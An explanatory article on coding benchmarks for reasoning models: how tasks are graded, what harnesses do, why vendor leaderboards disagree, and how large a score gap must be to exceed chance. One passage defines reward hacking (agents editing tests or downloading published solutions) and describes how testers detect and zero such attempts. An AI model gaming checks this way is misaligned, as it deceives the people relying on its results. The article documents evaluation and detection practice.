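# Coding benchmarks for reasoning models from different vendors, and whether the rankings hold when the task or the harness changes

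## What does a coding benchmark measure, and what exactly is being ranked?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of checking the answers. Vendors and independent testers run language models on the tasks and rank the models by how many they solve. These rankings cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and many others, and vendors quote them when they launch a product. The scores may reflect more than the model, because whoever ran the test also chose the instructions, tools, machine and time limit. Other choices could have changed the scores, but it is harder to determine whether they would also have changed the order of the models.

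Most of the models near the top are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The research group Epoch AI dates the first of them to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini. Some vendors let users switch the thinking off, so testers can roughly measure its effect. The testing company Vals AI reports in *LiveCodeBench*, its table of results on contest problems, that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 83.67% of the problems with thinking and 75.03% without. With thinking on, the model used about nine times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem.

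### Grading by running the code

Comparing a model's code with a reference answer line by line works badly because two correct programs can look nothing alike. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of comparison with BLEU, a measure of text overlap, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than working ones. They instead ran each program against the unit tests for its problem, which are short pieces of code that call the program with known inputs and check what it returns. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. They argued for this method partly because programmers judge each other's code in much the same way.

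A model's score depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the same problems and found that almost all scores fell, by up to 19.3% when models had one try per problem. So a pass means that the tests found no fault, but the program may still be wrong. These tests also don't measure whether the code is readable, fast or easy to maintain.

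### One repository task from start to finish

Many current comparisons use longer tasks set inside real software projects. The example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this example as a well-made task.

SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function, kernS, that turns a string into a formula. A user reported that it crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code referred to a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it act, receives the text of that report, known as the issue, and the project's code from before the bug was fixed.

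The model works in a container, an isolated environment with the project and its dependencies already installed. In the simplest set-ups it has one tool, the Bash command line. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes the loop of mini-swe-agent, a widely used program of this kind. The model issues one command, the program runs it and appends the command and its result to the conversation, and the model reads the longer conversation before issuing the next command. The instructions reproduced in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) tell the model to inspect the repository, reproduce the problem where possible, change only the source files that the task needs, run any visible tests, and leave the test files alone. On the SymPy issue, a sensible approach would be to find kernS, trigger the crash, edit the function so that it no longer uses kern before it has a value, and try the failing line again.

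The model ends its work by submitting a patch, a list of the lines it removed and added. In the loop that the evaluation toolkit EvalScope documents, the model prints an agreed phrase followed by the patch. Grading can then start from a clean copy of the code. The software in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) fetches the patch from the agent's container, applies it in another container and runs the tests there.

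The agent never sees those tests. Some of them failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it. For this issue, one such test checks that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") equals 2*x/(x-1). Others passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something unrelated. The task counts as solved only if all of the tests pass, so a patch that repairs kernS but breaks one other function gets no credit.

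Runs are fairly long, and they fail in different ways. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) covers 8,649 runs of mini-swe-agent with three models. The runs averaged 36.6 steps, with a limit of 75. Of the 3,068 failed runs, 2,075 ended in a wrong patch and 820 hit the step limit. The remaining 173 submitted nothing, submitted something the grader could not evaluate, or stopped on a technical error. More than a quarter of the failures therefore came at a limit the researchers chose. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more steps, but the final percentage counts them the same as wrong answers.

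### The main kinds of task

HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems that Chen and colleagues released in 2021, is the oldest coding benchmark still commonly cited. Each problem gives the name of a single function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. One problem, incr_list, requires a function that adds one to every number in a list, which takes a single line of code. Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, solved 28.8% of the set. Vals AI now describes HumanEval as saturated, meaning that many models score close to 100% and it no longer separates them.

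Contest problems are harder but still self-contained. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects them from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs, then writes a whole program, which is checked against about 17 hidden tests. Every problem has a contest date, so testers can guard against models having seen the answers in training by using only problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench has also saturated. Vals AI stopped running it on new models, and in its final table, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.52% and the top twenty models are less than four percentage points apart.

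Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced repository repair, the SymPy kind of task, in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 Python repositories. They kept the 2,294 that had resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average human fix touches about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later subset that human developers screened, became standard in model announcements until OpenAI stopped using the subset in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks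 or their solutions have entered training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

Terminal-Bench widens the work to anything an agent can do through a command line, such as compiling software, training a small model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a worked solution that proves the task possible. The instructions for one task, query-optimize, originally specified one dialect of the database query language SQL while its tests were written for another, and the maintainers rewrote the task for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The result of a task need not be a patch, since version 3.0 accepts database snapshots, compiled programs and formal proofs.

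Terminal-Bench's maintainers replace tasks as models improve. They call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five, and they dropped two saturated tasks in version 4.0. Top scores on the older version 2.1 are near the maximum. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, archived in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64%. Models still have room to improve on version 4.0, where the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

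In other tasks, the code already works and the agent has to make it faster. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 of these, built from nine Python libraries. The agent gets the codebase and a slow workload, and its patch must cut the running time without breaking existing tests. The score is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's, rather than a share of tasks solved. If the expert made the code 5 times faster and the agent 1.2 times, the agent gets 1.2/5 = 0.24. A patch that breaks the tests counts as no speedup, which in this example still gives 1/5 = 0.20. *GSO* (2025) has similar tasks but marks each attempt as a success or failure. According to Epoch AI, an attempt succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the human speedup.

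### The harness

Unless the model answers in one go, as in HumanEval, a benchmark needs software between the model and the task. This software is called the harness, or the scaffold in many sources. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) gives a precise definition that isn't specific to the medical tasks it studies. A harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T, which operate on the state of the run, s. The state includes the history so far, the files, any plan, and the remaining budget. Each turn goes as follows.

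1. T inspects the state s and decides whether to stop.
2. If the run goes on, C builds the context c = C(s), which is everything that the model will see on this turn.
3. The model responds to c with an action a.
4. U executes a in the task environment, collects the resulting observation and updates the state.

The model appears in only one of the four lines, and its only input there is what C supplies. For mini-swe-agent on the SymPy issue, C supplies the instructions and the conversation so far, U runs a Bash command and appends the output, and T ends the run when the model submits or reaches the step limit. Wang and colleagues define an agent as a model paired with a harness, and they assign the score to that pair.

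Commercial harnesses contain much more than that. The agent design survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents into six components.

| Component | What it handles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turning raw signals into something the model can read | Terminal output, file differences, logs |
| Context manager | What enters the model's context, when and in what form | System instructions, retrieved files, summaries of earlier steps |
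| Control loop | The sequence of steps and the end of the run | Retries, stopping rules, handing work to another agent |
| Action interface | Turning the model's output into operations | Shell commands, file edits, calls to other programs |
| State and artifact store | What persists between steps | Conversation history, plans, checkpoints |
| Verification and governance | Checks and limits on what the agent does | Tests, permission gates, budget control |

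Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are native harnesses, which each vendor ships for use with its own models. They can also change the model's settings. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard fix or adjust the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks, in ways that outside testers cannot see or correct. Epoch AI's own leaderboard keeps only the best combination of model and harness for each model, so two neighbouring entries may come from different harnesses. SWE-bench has a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing language models, alongside a full leaderboard for whole systems.

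Each entry on a leaderboard is therefore a configuration of one model, one harness and one fixed set of settings, even if the entry shows only the model's name.

### From passes and failures to an order

The usual score is the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks solved when each is attempted once. Chen and colleagues defined the general measure, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts at a task pass, the estimate is 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k). For k = 1 this is c/n, so three successes in five attempts count as 0.6, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Recording more attempts (a larger n) makes the estimate steadier, while a larger k changes what is being estimated. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Differences between pass rates are given in percentage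 points, or points for short.

Sorting the pass rates gives a ranking, and Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two rankings agree. It equals 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. To calculate it, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences, add them up, and put the sum into

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. Here are five invented models, first in a baseline test, then with less time, then in a different harness.

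| Model | Baseline | Shorter time limit | Different harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70% (1st) | 55% (1st) | 65% (2nd) |
| Birch | 66% (2nd) | 51% (2nd) | 71% (1st) |
| Cedar | 60% (3rd) | 45% (3rd) | 60% (3rd) |
| Elm | 54% (4th) | 39% (4th) | 49% (5th) |
| Fir | 50% (5th) | 35% (5th) | 55% (4th) |
| Average | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| ρ with baseline | – | 1.0 | 0.8 |

When the harness changes, four models each move one place and Cedar keeps its rank, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

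A value of ρ means little without the scores beside it. Suppose Ash dropped from first to last and the other four each moved up one place. Then Σd² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ is exactly 0, although Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir have kept their order among themselves. Swapping two adjacent models also lowers ρ by the same amount whether their scores are a tenth of a point or twenty points apart, and whether they are at the top or the bottom of the ranking.

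### A shift in the scores and a shift in the order

In the invented table, the shorter time limit lowers every model's score by 15 points. Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other would therefore be badly misleading, but the best model stays the same. The different harness leaves the average at 60% but puts a different model in first place, so a tester who looked only at averages would miss the change in ranking.

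Wang and colleagues split a score into a grand mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, an interaction between the two, and the variation from one run to the next, which shows why these are separate findings. Within a single harness, the grand mean and the harness effect are the same for every model, so they cannot change the order, whatever their size. A change of harness can reorder the models only through the interaction, which is a harness effect that differs from model to model, or through random variation between runs. In the table, the different harness adds 5 points to Birch and Fir and takes 5 from Ash and Elm, so the average stays the same. An interaction can also change the gap between models without reordering them. If Birch had gained 2 points and Ash had lost 1, Ash's lead would have shrunk from 4 points to 1.

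Real data tend to be a mixture. Terminal-Bench published results for six models on version 2.1 and on the much harder version 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Every model scores 50 to 62 points lower on version 3.0 than on version 2.1. The order changes much less, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.77, and Fable 5 leads on both versions. Grok 4.5 moves the most, from second to fourth, but the models in second, third and fourth place on version 2.1 were within 0.9 points of each other, a gap that chance alone might produce. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows from 4.9 points to 12.7, which ρ does not measure. On version 3.0, the Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT-5.6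 models in Codex, and Grok 4.5 in the command-line tool of the code editor Cursor. The scores therefore rank pairs of model and harness, so a higher score could come from a better model or a better harness.

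## How are models from different vendors compared, and what does each design hold fixed?

When two leaderboard entries differ in both the model and the harness, the gap between them has more than one possible source. In symbols, the split that Wang and colleagues proposed gives the score of model m in harness h as

score(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h) + noise.

The terms are, in order, the grand mean, the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the interaction between the two, and noise. Two models in the same harness share μ and b(h), so the gap between models 1 and 2 is a(1) − a(2) + c(1, h) − c(2, h), plus noise. If the models run in different harnesses, the gap also includes the difference between the two harness effects.

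Comparisons between vendors mostly follow one of four designs, which differ in who picks the harness.

| Design | Harness | What stays fixed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch table | Whatever each vendor chose | Usually only the task set | How well does a model do under settings its maker picked? |
| Shared harness | One for all models | Tasks, harness, instructions, limits | Which model does best in this harness? |
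| Native harnesses | The one each vendor ships | Tasks, limits, grading | Which product does best? |
| Full cross | Every model in every harness | Tasks, limits, grading | How much of a gap comes from the model, the harness or the match between them? |

### Launch tables

A vendor announcing a model usually publishes its scores next to those of rival models. Digital Applied (2026) summarises how Anthropic did this in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own models at maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials. It took the rivals' scores from their own publications and did not rerun their models, so the settings may have differed.

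In Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from June 2026, the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 depends on which figures are compared. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) plots OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures are 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Mythos 5, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 3.7 points. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5, from runs in mini-swe-agent, is 88.0%. A companion table from R&D World (2026) lists that figure beside 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which puts Mythos 5 ahead by 4.6 points.

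A vendor also decides what counts as a model. OpenAI's figures included GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode in which the model directs several copies of itself. It scored 91.9%, compared with 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

### One harness for every model

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes runs on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. CAIS ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2, instead of leaving the choice to vendors. Terminus 2 offers a command line and no other tools. Every task had 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a 100-minute limit. CAIS also hid each project's version history and blocked access to GitHub, where an agent could have found the published fix.

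To check the set-up, CAIS ran three OpenAI models in Codex as well, and compared its results with the vendors' own.

| Model | Terminus 2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Vendor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

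GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the vendors' figures but trails it by 6.2 points in Terminus 2. All three OpenAI models did worse in Terminus 2 than in Codex, while Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2 than in Anthropic's own test. Terminus 2 gives every model the same tools, but it may suit Claude models better than GPT models. A shared harness leaves that difference, the interaction term, in the gap between the models' scores, so the Terminus 2 result isn't necessarily the true one. The harness also can't explain all of the change, since GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower when CAIS ran it in Codex than in OpenAI's report.

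The SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" board runs every model on SWE-bench Verified with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists the top ten after a full rerun. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, both at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6%. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best entry, tied with two others at 72.8%, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 70.8%. Less than seven points separated first place from tenth. Willison, a software developer, considers the single system prompt important for a fair comparison, but notes that the board cannot measure the quality of different harnesses or of prompts tuned to a model. The board also lacked GPT-5.3-Codex, which Willison regarded as OpenAI's best coding model at the time. He guessed that OpenAI did not yet offer it through its API, which outside testers need to run a model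 in a shared harness.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, runs a standardised leaderboard that gives each model one attempt at each of the 731 public tasks. In June 2026, Digital Applied put the gap between vendor-reported scores and Scale's standardised scores at 17.3 points. But even this leaderboard seems to mix harnesses. The coding-tool vendor Morph, which copied it on September 14, noted that a footnote marks the top three rows as mini-swe-agent runs, which suggests that the rows below used something else. Morph also found no entry for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard can still be sound for the models it includes, but its top rank is weak evidence of which model leads now.

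### Native harnesses

On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Grok models in Grok Build. All models get the same 66 tasks and the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. Most entries use the "max" effort setting, but Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 ran at "xhigh", and the Gemini models at "high".

The native design also has gaps. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-swe-agent, although Google has its own harness, Gemini CLI. The leaderboard therefore does not show how either model would perform in a native harness. Terminal-Bench lists grants for the leaderboard runs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX's AI division and the Laude Institute, but none from Google.

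The main argument for native harnesses is that people use them. A developer who subscribes to Claude Code gets a Claude model together with Anthropic's instructions, tools and way of managing context, and a Terminus 2 score doesn't measure that combination. Vendors also work to fit their models and harnesses to each other, and testing a model with a bare command line leaves out the benefit of that work. A generic harness might even lower a model's score because its vendor adapted it to better tools.

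A shared harness comes closer to isolating the model than native harnesses do. If Anthropic improved Claude Code without changing Opus 5.5, the model's native score would rise, and a reader could easily mistake this for progress in the model. A shared test also better suits companies that build their own coding tools on a vendor's model, because they don't use the vendor's harness. But it still measures each model in only one harness, and the GPT-5.4 results show that a supposedly neutral harness can favour one vendor. The native score is the better guide for choosing a finished product. I would trust a shared-harness result when choosing a model to build on only after seeing it repeated in a second harness.

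### The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis publishes the most detailed comparison of models in vendors' own harnesses, the Coding Agent Index. Each row is one configuration, which it calls an agent variant, and *Coding Agent Benchmarks* charts 65 of them. Version 2.1 of the index, current since November 2026, combines three benchmarks, according to *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

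| Component | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes real open-source repositories | 0 if it fails any essential check, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes jobs through a command line | Pass or fail, by tests |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Traces code and explains how it behaves | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

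Each variant attempts all 322 tasks three times, for 966 attempts. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, then the three benchmarks with equal weight. Because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, each of its tasks counts twice as much. Going from no successes to three on one Terminal-Bench task adds 100/(3 × 66) ≈ 0.5 points to the index.

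Artificial Analysis scores only the Terminal-Bench part with tests alone. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, and the repository questions are open-ended, so both need a language model as a judge. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. For the repository questions, it takes five votes on each of 1,306 criteria.

Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, which vendors' safety systems often block. When a vendor's system stops an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times and records a zero if every rerun is blocked. When the model itself declines and the attempt ends, Artificial Analysis records a zero without a rerun. A variant with 2% of its attempts blocked can therefore have lost at most 2 points.

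Some products pass a job to a fallback model when the first model refuses it. Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other, so part of the score can come from a model that the row does not name. This matters most for Anthropic's Fable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

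Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a separate test. Fallback models helped in 23 of 267 attempts, and counting those as failures cut Fable 5.1's score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference is 16 attempts, so 16 of the 23 had passed. On the leaderboard that Vals AI archived in October, the lower score would move Fable 5.1 from fourth place to below Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is eighth, if the other scores stayed the same. Either way of counting seems reasonable, because a subscriber gets the fallback model's help, but someone who wants to know what Fable 5.1 can do would want to exclude Opus's successes.

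Reward hacking means passing a task without doing the work, for example by editing the tests or downloading a published solution. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of every passing attempt, and Artificial Analysis gives a zero to those it flags. An agent may read a library's documentation. It may also search for the solution, if it fails to find it and then works out the answer itself. On FrontierCode, a rule-based scanner looks for forbidden steps and sends doubtful cases to Claude Opus 5.5. The index therefore relies on an OpenAI model for grading and Anthropic models for detecting cheating, while both companies compete on it. This isn't evidence of bias, but it would be worth checking the results with judges from other developers.

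Version 2.1 of the index is the eighth since May 2026. Of the original three components, only the repository questions remain, and they are now graded differently, so September and November scores are on different scales. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at 62, Claude Opus 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 55. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 62% on the repository questions and 68% on DeepSWE, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 72%. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE, the only component on which Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

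In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had not improved on GPT-6 Astra in the coding index, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol's score on the repository questions fell 14 points because it more often left out key facts. With equal weights, that drop lowers the index by 14/3 ≈ 4.7 points, so Sol's other two scores must have risen by a combined 5 points or so. A reader who saw only the total would think Sol had become slightly worse at coding in general.

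### Crossing models with harnesses

Only a full cross can separate all the terms in the equation, and it needs repeated runs to distinguish the interaction from noise. Few testers attempt it, partly because it is expensive. One full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $4,700 with Claude Opus 5.5, $3,300 with GPT-6 Astra, $3,700 with Grok 4.7 and $2,700 with GLM-5.3. Running all four models in each of four harnesses would take 16 runs and cost roughly $58,000, if each model cost the same in every harness.

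Artificial Analysis runs a smaller version with two cheaper models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum effort. Each harness keeps its default settings unless Z.ai or the harness's developer has published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash. The GPT-6 Luna runs use the same settings, except where the connection to OpenAI requires a change. This keeps the two models comparable within a harness, though settings chosen for GLM-5.3-Flash might favour it. Hosting varies between harnesses, because Artificial Analysis serves GLM-5.3-Flash itself except in Devin CLI, which runs both models on the servers of its developer, Cognition.

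The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard also partly crosses models with harnesses, listing GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each in its native harness and in Terminus 2. All three scored lower in Terminus 2.

### Who leads in late 2026?

Leaderboards differ in how they compare models and what they hold fixed, even when they use the same benchmark. The table shows each developer's best result on three leaderboards. Open-weight models are models whose developers release the trained parameters for others to run.

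| Developer | Terminal-Bench 4.0, mostly native harnesses (October 2026) | Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (November 2026) | Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% (1st) | Outside the top three | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.64% (1st) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 58.2% (3rd and 4th) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 64.1% (3rd) | GPT-6 Astra, 87.27% (2nd) |
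| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 19.1% (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 65.2% (2nd) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 81.27% (8th) |
| Open-weight developers | GLM-5.3, 41.8% (9th) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67.2% (1st) | Outside the top eight |

In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. Among models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index.

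Much of the disagreement comes from which models each board includes. The October Terminal-Bench board has no Gemini 4 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.2, so Google's 17th place belongs to an older and smaller model. By contrast, Artificial Analysis had tested Opus 5.5 by October, and its 64.8% in Claude Code would have put it third on the November list. A score one point lower would have kept it out of the top three, so its absence there does not show that it did badly.

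Evaluators disagree more directly about Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis has Fable 5.1 ahead, 91.4% to 89.9%, while Vals AI has Astra ahead, 87.27% to 85.02%. The leader also changes with the task set. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first on Senior SWE-bench, with 39.3% to Astra's 36.8%. On Snorkel's Agentic Coding 2.0 board, Astra leads with 47.6% and no Claude model is in the top three.

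General rankings are a poor substitute for coding rankings. Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, 166 to 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the reverse on the software engineering part, where Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 professional domains but called it bad at software engineering.

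### One model, six scores

GPT-6 Astra has results from enough testers to show which settings lie behind each number.

| Where the score appears | Score | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard | 58.2% | 66 tasks, Codex, max effort |
| Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | 56% | Same tasks, harness and effort, but a different tester and three attempts per task |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 59% | Same tasks and effort, but mini-swe-agent in place of Codex |
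| Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard | 87.4% | The 89 easier tasks of version 2.1, Codex |
| Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.27% | Same 89 tasks, but Terminus 2 in place of Codex |
| Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | Same 89 tasks, "high" effort |

The published rates on the 4.0 leaderboard are consistent with five attempts per task. For example, 58.2% is 192 passes out of 330 attempts. The harness listed in the third row is based on a post, archived by the newsletter The Code, in which Artificial Analysis announced a switch from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent.

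The benchmark version makes the largest difference, around 30 points. Within one version, Astra's scores stay within about 3 points of each other, whether it runs in OpenAI's harness or a generic one. The leaderboards report margins of 2.8 points (version 4.0) and 1.8 points (version 2.1), so the differences within a version are too small to attribute to any one setting.

Fable 5.1's score varies more between the two testers. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, it scored 57.9% in Claude Code, 0.3 points behind Astra. On the same tasks in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis recorded 52%, 7 points behind Astra. The wider gap could come from the change of harness or from a difference in how the two testers handled Fable's refusals.

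## How large must a gap be before it means more than chance?

On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's 0.3-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 equals one extra pass in 330 attempts. Few people would expect that order to hold in a second run. Larger gaps are harder to judge. For example, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 each led the other in one comparison, with gaps of 3.7 and 4.6 points.

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since an equally good set might have suited another model better. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A company that cares only about the exact tasks in the benchmark can ignore data noise, but anyone who treats them as a sample of programming work has to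 allow for both. Rerunning the benchmark reveals only prediction noise, so a model could get the same score every time and still owe its lead to the choice of tasks.

### From a pass rate to a margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual method. It treats the n tasks as random draws from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share p of them in one run, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool, is

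SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the margin of error is 3.5 points either way. This margin covers chance in both which tasks were drawn and how each attempt turned out.

If two models with scores near 80% were tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, their standard errors of 1.8 points each would combine to √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points. The gap would then have to reach 1.96 × 2.5 ≈ 5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in twenty. With 66 tasks, as on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and scores near 60% from one attempt each, the gap would have to reach about 17 points.

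Most comparisons can detect smaller gaps than this, because both models attempt the same tasks. A task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help to rank them. If these make up a share d of the n tasks in the benchmark, and the gap is small, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). When the models disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.1/500) = 1.4 points, so a gap of about 2.8 points, or two standard errors, is enough to suggest more than chance.

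McNemar's test works directly with the disagreements. Here is an invented pair of models with scores of 80.0% and 76.8%:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 367 | 33 |
| A fails | 17 | 83 |

The test ignores the 450 tasks on which A and B agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 50 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 33–17 would occur 3.3% of the time, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 32–18, a gap of 2.8 points, would occur 6.5% of the time, so that gap is not significant. It does pass a common approximation, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. This gives 14/√50 = 1.98, just above the threshold of 1.96. The exact test is therefore slightly stricter than the 2.8-point rule and requires a gap of 3.2 points here.

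A benchmark can still miss a real gap of that size. If A's true lead were exactly 2.8 points, the measured lead would fall short of 2.8 about half the time. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real gap, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% takes a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or 4 points in this example. Detecting a true 2-point gap with the same power would take about 2,000 tasks, and a 1-point gap nearly 8,000.

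Readers often have only the total scores and can't count the tasks on which two models disagree. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired gap about equals that of a single score. For scores near 80% on 500 tasks, a gap must then exceed about 3.5 points to mean more than chance.

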